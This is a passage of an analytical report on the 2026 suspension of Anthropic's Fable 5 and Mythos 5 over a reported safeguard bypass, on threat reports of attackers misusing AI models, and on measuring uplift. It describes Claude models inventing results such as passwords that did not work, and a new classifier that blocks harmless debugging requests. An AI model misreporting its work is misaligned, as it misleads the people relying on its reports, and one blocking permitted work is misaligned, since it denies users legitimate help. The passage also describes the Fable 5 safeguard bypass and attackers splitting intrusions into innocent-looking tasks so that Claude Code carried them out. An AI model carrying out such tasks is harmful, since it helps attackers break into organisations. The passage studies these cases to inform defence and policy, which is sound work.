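Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5's safeguards that week and reported its findings to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

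On Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. in Washington it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and risked civil and criminal penalties if it did so without one. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes.

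The controls did not apply to American citizens, but they covered many other people in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, because the US government treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

A failure of Fable 5's safeguards does not by itself explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)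 quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the White House did not raise Chinese access when it discussed the bypass. Amazon's finding may have prompted the order, but it may not have been the only reason for it.

### The administration's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account the next day. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the safeguards separating the public model from the full abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

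Unnamed officials went further. One blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business also reported that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, which would be far worse than anything Anthropic or Moussouris described. The government published no evidence for this. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the government had not published the order or the reason for it either.

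The two sides also give conflicting accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that the company's first position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only the demand to withdraw the model, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be roughly true. Anthropic left the models running past the deadline while telling officials that other models could do the same things, and an official who expected a fix could easily have taken that as a refusal.

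In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the procedure did not require it. The government had only about a day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter to assess Amazon's finding, whatever CAISI had concluded about Fable 5 earlier.

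There is a case for moving that fast, which Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. If a bypass gave foreign attackers the abilities of Mythos, a careful two-week review could finish too late. But this reasoning holds only if the bypass could plausibly lead to serious harm, and Anthropic denied that it could.

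### Anthropic's account and Moussouris's reading

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen the technique identify a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models across the industry over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

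The first statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June. It sounds less routine than finding minor flaws, since the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour a borderline case within its safety margin of probably harmless requests.

Moussouris supports Anthropic on the main point. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and she described its test material for Luta Security. The researchers had tried Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with published vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. In her reading, they ended up with scripts for testing patches, which took several manual steps to make. She and Anthropic may be describing the same code in different words, because a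 test of a security patch normally has to trigger the flaw.

Her reading is useful but not fully independent. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, although by her account it did not pay her. She had also opposed badly drafted export controls for years. On the other hand, she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the department that issued the order, and she risked her professional reputation on a description that Amazon or the government could have contradicted by publishing the report. An administration source complained to Axios that officials saw the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

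The open letter against the controls carries less weight than one might expect from the number of security specialists who signed it. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the report, so they could judge whether defenders need this sort of help, but not what Fable 5 had done.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with the government and with Amazon, and tested less capable models on the same vulnerabilities. On 30 June it reported these results:

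| Model | Developer | Identified the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |

If these results are right, Fable 5 gave attackers little or no help with these particular flaws that they could not have got from other models. The order left all eight other models available, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model.

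But a test that every model passes cannot show how much their abilities differ. Anthropic reported at launch that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work only because its classifiers detected the requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. When the classifiers miss a request, the model underlying Mythos 5 answers it. The administration's worry is most reasonable here, because a technique that worked on simple flaws might also have worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

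Anthropic says that the reported technique did not expose any cyber ability unique to the Mythos models. An experiment could have tested this by taking vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds but Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 miss, then checking whether the technique gets Fable 5 to identify them. Anthropic's account describes no such experiment. The flaws in Amazon's report could not settle the matter, because the researchers already knew about all of them.

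Anthropic also did not say how many attempts each model needed, how much code it had to search, or how often it reported flaws that weren't there. These details affect uplift even for easy flaws. An unskilled attacker gains much more from a model that finds a vulnerability on its first attempt than from one that finds it on its tenth, among dozens of false alarms.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger lies in the underlying model, and Amazon's finding mattered because it suggested that the model's safeguards were weak. This position is coherent, and Anthropic's comparison does not refute it. But one borderline case is thin evidence of weak safeguards, given that testers had still found no general way around them.

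### The terms of the return

Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

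Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why its own department needed to stop the model.

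The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which passed both parts of Anthropic's comparison. A user asking about the flaws in Amazon's report would therefore probably still get help, but from Opus 4.8. The new classifier could be more useful against an attacker looking for flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

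The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. An outside evaluation, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark after its return, roughly ten points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in which the model diagnoses faults from the records of running software. Its score on those tasks fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while its score on building integrations fell by two points and its results on a separate benchmark of professional work barely changed. Mercor did not separate the classifier's effect from that of any other changes to the model, but a filter that often mistakes debugging for an attack would produce this pattern.

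In the rest of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

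Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter that Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw. He reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It was not immediately clear which of the changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

These promises bind only Anthropic, but the episode also put pressure on its competitors. Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that every American developer now had a reason to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out. Thomas and colleagues report that on 26 June OpenAI said it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the supposedly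 voluntary path in the June executive order.

### Bypasses and the harm they allow

No developer knows how to build a model whose safeguards nobody can bypass. A rule that required withdrawal after any bypass would therefore eventually apply to every leading model, and officials would have to choose which companies to enforce it against.

Such a rule would also penalise cautious developers, because users can bypass only the safeguards that a developer has put in place. With a safety margin as wide as Anthropic's, even getting a harmless request answered can count as a safeguard failure. GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass, and OpenAI received no such order over it. A developer could try to avoid such an order by blocking almost everything, which would hurt defenders, or by removing its safeguards, which would help attackers.

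People who find bypasses might also become less willing to report them. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, as a responsible tester should. The next company in its position may hesitate if it expects a report to shut down a product it has invested in or that its customers use.

A rule based on harm would start with what the bypass lets an attacker do. Anthropic proposed a draft scale for this in July, after starting work on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor first scores how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what available tools already allow. If it takes them no further, the scoring stops and the finding is only informational. Otherwise the assessor considers how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort is needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Amazon's finding would score zero by Anthropic's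 own comparison.

A company that has just lost a product for more than two weeks is not neutral about such a scale, so someone else should do the scoring. But security specialists have long rated software vulnerabilities on a common severity scale, and they don't expect a manufacturer to withdraw a product over every minor flaw.

Measuring harm takes time, and a serious bypass could do damage while the testers work. Even some harsh critics of the June order want the government to be able to act before testing is finished. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, an essay that calls the affair about as stupid as it could have been, still says the White House needs the power to have a model like Fable taken offline. Lawyers disagreed about whether the White House already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the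 research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written the underlying laws for publicly accessible AI systems.

An emergency order could still depend on harm. Officials would have to name the dangerous ability they believed a bypass had unlocked, and the order would lapse after a few days unless tests confirmed that ability. In June, this rule would have made the government and Anthropic check immediately whether the technique unlocked anything that Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 could not do.

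## How attackers have used security guidance from AI models

The dispute over Fable 5 was about what help attackers might get from a model. Most public evidence of the help they have received comes from AI developers, who investigate suspicious accounts, ban some and describe a selection of cases in threat reports.

### OpenAI's "gray zone"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes three groups that tried to use ChatGPT for hacking. Russian speakers with apparent links to criminal gangs worked on malware. So did Korean speakers whose interests resembled those of North Korean hackers, though OpenAI could not confirm who they were. Chinese speakers improved their hacking tools and wrote phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing malware. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks.

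OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests. Much of the remaining activity fell into what it calls a "gray zone", where requests such as translating a text, changing code or building a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Many of the Korean speakers' requests could have come from someone debugging software or developing a browser, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025).

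The Russian speakers' activity is a clear example of decomposed misuse. ChatGPT refused to write malicious programs for them, so they asked for components and probably assembled these elsewhere. OpenAI describes the components as not inherently malicious, but this is debatable because some of the code helped programs avoid detection, which Anthropic now blocks as prohibited use. The size of the gray zone therefore depends partly on what each developer prohibits.

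Some of the evidence against these users came from outside their conversations. The Russian speakers had posted signs of their work in a criminal group's Telegram channel, and someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address that a member of the Chinese-speaking group used to register with ChatGPT. Without such clues, OpenAI would have found it harder to tell some of these users from ordinary programmers.

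OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given any of the groups novel offensive capabilities. It judged that the Russian speakers could have found the same help in public sources. The models could still have helped the Chinese speakers, who mainly wanted to work faster and write more convincingly in other languages. OpenAI did not estimate how much time they saved, and it could not see what any of the groups did with the answers outside ChatGPT.

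OpenAI's 2026 threat reports add little about hacking. Most concern scams or influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion, as in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. They do show some limits of refusing and monitoring. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A hacker might also look elsewhere after a refusal, although a working exploit is harder to replace than a propaganda plan.

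AI developers also rely on outsiders to find some misuse. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI says it began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from WhatsApp.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In the cases OpenAI described in 2025, people applied a model's answers themselves. A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation in which the company's model did much of the hacking. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

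The group used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands as well as write code. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for vulnerabilities, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

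The operators lied about who they were and presented the attack as separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The campaign was still decomposed misuse, but the operators didn't have to apply Claude's answers themselves. An attacker who can get a model to carry out a step has less need for an explanation of it. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity continued for so long.

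Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that it has since become less of an obstacle.

The estimate of 80 to 90% leaves out a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software that coordinated Claude's tasks, and that this was the hardest part (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Klein thought a campaign like this would have taken a team of about ten without AI, which suggests a large saving in labour, though this rests on one investigator's judgement.

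### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Many security specialists complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that government agencies often publish them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

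Publishing the indicators would have helped defenders and made it easier to confirm the intrusions. It probably would not have shown how much Claude contributed, since a victim's records look much the same whether a person or a model enters a stolen password.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, raised a more important doubt. She wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones the attackers could have done with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable Claude's output was. By Anthropic's account, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, so some of the speed that Anthropic attributes to Claude may have come from those tools.

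The low success rate is also hard to interpret. SC Media put it at roughly 10 to 17% and said it could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI. Murray suggested that Claude's false reports of success might explain it. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often similar groups break into similar targets without AI. Getting into four of 30 large organisations with very little staff time might be a good result for the attackers.

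The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Tiffany Saade, who works on AI security at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and suspected they wanted to be noticed. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

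Anthropic has an interest in appearing both capable and vigilant. But it also admitted, against that interest, that attackers had deceived its model for long enough to break into several organisations and that the model had invented results. The critics give good reasons to treat the 80 to 90% estimate and the attribution as unconfirmed, but they offer little evidence that the campaign did not happen.

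### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's largest study of misuse, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others in the same period, but the researchers chose these because they had enough detail to identify what the users were trying to do.

They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of what intruders do. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 goals ATT&CK listed at the time. The table shows some of the uses they found. One account can appear in several rows.

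| What the user sought Claude's help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Building malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software or other defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most users therefore sought help preparing for an attack, and far fewer used Claude to move around inside a network. The categories are less informative about the kind of help users got, because ATT&CK classifies what an attacker does. A request to explain how intruders move between machines and an instruction to do it could both count as the same technique. Since 80% of the users misused Claude Code, the sample probably includes relatively few people who only wanted explanations.

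#### How the researchers scored risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. Under such a formula, a user who built working malware could score zero if investigators found no victim, but adding the ratings still gives the account a substantial score.

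This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate. But as the researchers acknowledge, the score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed. A score of 60 doesn't mean an account is twice as likely to cause damage as one with a score of 30.

The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but it could in principle explain all of it. For example, there might be 1,000 attackers using Claude in each half-year, 600 of them medium risk or higher. If Anthropic catches 100 of those 600 in the first half, along with 200 low-risk attackers, 33% of the banned accounts are medium risk or higher. If it then gets better at detecting the riskier group and catches 255 of them in the second half, along with another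 200 low-risk attackers, the share rises to 56% even though the attackers have not changed.

The researchers also found that users' requests had changed. Requests to find user accounts on a network became 8.9% more common and requests for automated data theft 6.2% more common, while requests to develop tools and other capabilities became 12% less common. This fits their view that attackers were using Claude more often inside networks they had already entered. Anthropic may also have become better at noticing such activity, which could produce the same pattern. Attackers probably did become more ambitious as models improved, but these figures don't show by how much.

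#### Why counting techniques does not identify the riskiest users

The study found only a weak relationship between the number of techniques a user sought help with and the user's risk score. The correlation was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in the number of techniques therefore account for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The median user sought help with 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

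The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because its software linked the techniques into a largely autonomous operation. Technical skill was also a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score.

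Hands-on work inside a victim's network was a better sign of risk. The 54 users who had Claude help them move from machine to machine scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method may explain some of that gap, because the score includes the model's contribution to the harm, which is presumably larger when Claude helps during a live intrusion.

### From advice to execution

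Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It describes a shift in AI's role in hacking "from assistant to orchestrator". In most of the hacking operations it covers, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of only answering questions. People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and decided how to profit from it.

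A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14, mostly in pursuit of European political parties and the media, think tanks and software suppliers around them. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used automated research to find more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to maintain its tools with little human involvement.

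The activist's success rate of one in three is higher than the espionage group's in 2025, but a political party's website is probably easier to break into than a bank or a large technology company. The difference between the two rates is therefore weak evidence of how much Claude had improved.

Anthropic looks at whether AI increases the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It found few changes in the attacks, which still relied on stolen passwords, unpatched systems, phishing and SQL injection. In its view, the main change was lower cost, because AI did work that previously required skilled people. CyberScoop based its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, on this argument.

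OpenAI's 2025 finding of no novel capabilities looks less reassuring after these cases. Anthropic also says that no operation depended on an entirely new kind of attack, but some attackers used Claude to find vulnerabilities that were apparently unknown. A familiar technique can do a lot of damage if it exploits a new flaw, or an old one in dozens of places at once.

Some attackers still used Claude for engineering advice on their malware and surveillance tools. Anthropic also warns against judging an attack's harm by how autonomous it was, because people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Restrictions aimed only at autonomous attacks would miss those cases.

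Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. This helps explain why most of them involved AI running parts of an attack, while only 6.5% of the users in the 832-account study had Claude help them move through a network. The September cases show that spies, criminals and activists have all used AI to carry out attacks, but not that most attackers do. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google has also seen hackers linked to China move from simple questions to AI agents, and that Google says they can complete some campaigns in less than six hours.

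All the hacking cases Anthropic found involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos and says their safeguards greatly reduce what attackers can do with them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the period, and Mythos only to vetted organisations.

### Misuse that developers do not see

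These reports cover only the attackers that developers noticed, so they overrepresent conspicuous misuse. To appear in one, an attacker has to use a model that the developer can monitor, behave suspiciously enough to attract attention, and leave enough evidence for investigators to work out what happened. Anthropic then chose the most striking cases for its September report, which skews the sample further.

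An intruder might ask a model to explain SQL injection, get help with a broken log parser and close the conversation. Both requests look routine, so the model's developer may have no reason to ban the account, even if the explanation made the intrusion possible.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the figures. If 100 attackers ask for malware and 900 ask only for explanations, a developer might catch and ban 60 of the first group and nine of the second. People asking for malware would then make up 87% of the banned attackers but only 10% of all attackers. Nobody knows the real proportions. Anthropic found that 67% of the accounts in its sample sought help building malware, but this is not an estimate of how attackers in general use AI.

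The apparent shift from advice to execution may also be partly a selection effect. Developers can see the commands, the targets and sometimes the stolen data when a model runs an attack, but only a question and an answer when it explains a weakness. Even if both caused equal damage, threat reports would contain many more examples of execution.

Some attackers also disguise their requests as those of legitimate customers. The French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys for a month, so the requests seemed to come from the keys' owners. Other attackers can avoid commercial services by running open-weight models on their own or stolen computers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online campaigns emphasises locally run models. Morris reports that, according to Google, hackers have installed open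 models on compromised cloud networks, which lets them avoid services that might monitor them.

Anthropic may also have made the opposite error and mistaken some students or authorised testers for attackers. The more such people there are among the 832, the less the study shows about real attacks.

Even a complete list of attackers who used AI would not show how much it helped them. Anthropic's investigators see only the attacks that involved Claude, so they have to estimate what the same people could have done without it. Experienced investigators can make useful estimates, but they may find it hard to separate the model's effect from that of better tools, weak passwords or a lucky choice of target. Controlled tests can compare how people perform with and without AI, although the participants are usually not criminals attacking real networks.

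### What data would settle the matter

Researchers could learn much more about how attackers use AI guidance by starting from attacks instead of banned accounts. Police and incident response firms could select a sample of intrusions without first looking for signs of AI, then search seized computers and, where the law allows, chat histories for evidence of AI help. This would capture inconspicuous requests for explanations and some use of open-weight models. It would still miss intruders who are never caught, and they may be the most skilled.

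The same investigations could show how much misuse developers miss. If the police identified 200 intruders who had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned 30 of them, OpenAI's detection rate for that group would be 15%. A developer could make a second estimate by hiring testers to imitate different kinds of attackers, including people who ask only for explanations. It would then count how many of the testers were banned by investigators who didn't know about the test.

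Measuring uplift would require comparing similar attacks. Investigators could compare how long the same group took, how many people it needed and how often it succeeded before and after it started using AI. They would have to allow for other changes, since the group may also have gained experience or chosen easier targets. Anthropic could help by giving independent researchers the records of several intrusions, with the victims' details removed. Security professionals could then attempt the same tasks in a test network, some with only standard tools and some with Claude as well. This would answer much of Easterly's question about what AI really accelerated.

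Developers could publish some useful figures without waiting for the police. They could report, for each period, how many accounts they investigated and banned, and whether the users wanted a model to explain something, help with a single step, write finished malware or carry out an attack. They could also say when they changed their detection systems, and rescore a sample of older accounts with the new ones. If Anthropic rescored older accounts from the 832-account study, it could estimate how much of the rise from 33% to 56% came from better detection.

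Seized chat histories could show what intruders did after a model refused to help. They might have found the answer with a search engine, switched to an open-weight model or abandoned the attack. The case for withholding guidance depends heavily on how often they gave up.

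## How much the guidance adds to what attackers already have

Threat reports describe what attackers did with a model, but not what the same people would have managed without it. Uplift is the difference between the two. To measure it, a researcher has to choose a baseline, and that choice can greatly change the result.

### Choosing the comparison

A search engine is the obvious baseline for explanations. Anyone can look up SQL injection in a few seconds, so a model that explains it saves some time but reveals nothing new. For finding flaws, existing tools such as vulnerability scanners are a better baseline, since they did this work long before chatbots. A researcher can also compare one model with another, as Anthropic did in the Fable 5 dispute, or measure how much better a particular person does with the model than without it.

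These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same output. A free scanner may detect a flaw within seconds, but only for someone who can install it, configure it and interpret the results. If a chatbot gives a novice the same finding in plain English, with advice on what to do next, the uplift is zero compared with existing tools but large compared with the novice's own skill.

The draft scale Anthropic published for grading bypasses rates "capability gain", its term for uplift, from 0 to 4, mostly by how far the output takes an attacker beyond scanners, public exploit collections, comparable models and other available resources. For the highest score, the output must be as good as an expert's or save experts a lot of time, and its misuse must have severe consequences. The score goes down if many outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs expert judgement to pick out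 the good ones.

The score also depends on the date. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a bypass that let a model find the flaw would have counted as serious in December 2021 but scores zero today.

A flaw can score zero and still be dangerous, because the score measures only what the model adds. An attacker who finds an unpatched system can do as much damage as in 2021, and doesn't need the model to do it if they can use a scanner. Anthropic's zero may understate how much the model helps attackers who can't.

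Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, measures uplift by what the user would still have to supply after reading the answer. Someone with an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone with working code only has to point it at a target (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The company's graders score whole conversations, so partial answers that together form a working tool count as the tool.

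How far a user has progressed with the model's help is much easier to judge than how that help compares with every other resource, and this measure suits help given in pieces. But it counts all of that progress as the model's contribution, including the part a textbook would have covered.

### One hard step and four easy ones

The value of help also depends on where the attacker would otherwise get stuck. For example, suppose an attack has five steps, all of which have to work, and an attacker has a 0.2 chance of succeeding at the third step and a 0.9 chance at each of the others. Multiplying the five numbers gives about a 13% chance that the whole attack works. The table shows how different kinds of help would change that chance.

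| Help from the model | Calculation | Chance that the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 13% |
| One easy step rises to 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 14% |
| All four easy steps rise to 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 19% |
| The hard step rises to 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 39% |

Making all four easy steps nearly certain raises the chance of success by only six percentage points, while help with the hard step triples it. A model could therefore answer thousands of questions about log files and network settings without making many more attacks succeed, but a single explanation that gets people past the step that usually stops them could help attackers more than all of those answers. How malicious the explanation looks has little bearing on how much it helps, since the hard step might be as innocent as understanding how an unfamiliar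 payroll system stores its records.

The hard step also differs from person to person. An experienced intruder might struggle only to write a reliable exploit. A beginner might never get the first tool to run without advice on installing it that the experienced intruder would not need.

The calculation allows only one attempt at each step. If the attacker can try the hard step three times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting past it rises from 20% to 49%, and the chance of completing the whole attack rises to 32%, with no improvement in skill. Real attempts are rarely independent, because someone who misunderstands a system will probably fail for the same reason each time. Every failure also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. A model that explains each failure could make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

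Speed works in a similar way. Suppose a model cuts the time an attack takes from ten days to two without changing the 13% chance of success. The attacker can now try five organisations in the time one used to take, and has about a 50% chance of getting into at least one of them. If the model also persuades ten times as many people to try, the number of successful attacks could rise another tenfold, even though each attack still has a 13% chance of success.

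Help with easy steps matters mostly because it lets attackers work faster and attack more targets. For a criminal group that attacks hundreds of companies, saving an hour on each could be worth far more than the one percentage point in the table.

### Trials with people

Researchers can measure what a model adds to human skill by comparing how people perform with and without it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study of this kind, which Meta ran for its Llama 3 model. The participants were 62 employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half technical staff without that experience. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model.

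*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither experts nor novices did significantly better with the model than with the open internet alone. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have raised the later results or tiredness may have lowered them. The result is now mainly of historical interest because models have changed so much since then.

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran a larger and better-designed trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, some novices and some with more technical experience. The researchers gave a random half access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half no AI. The participants then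 worked through three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks.

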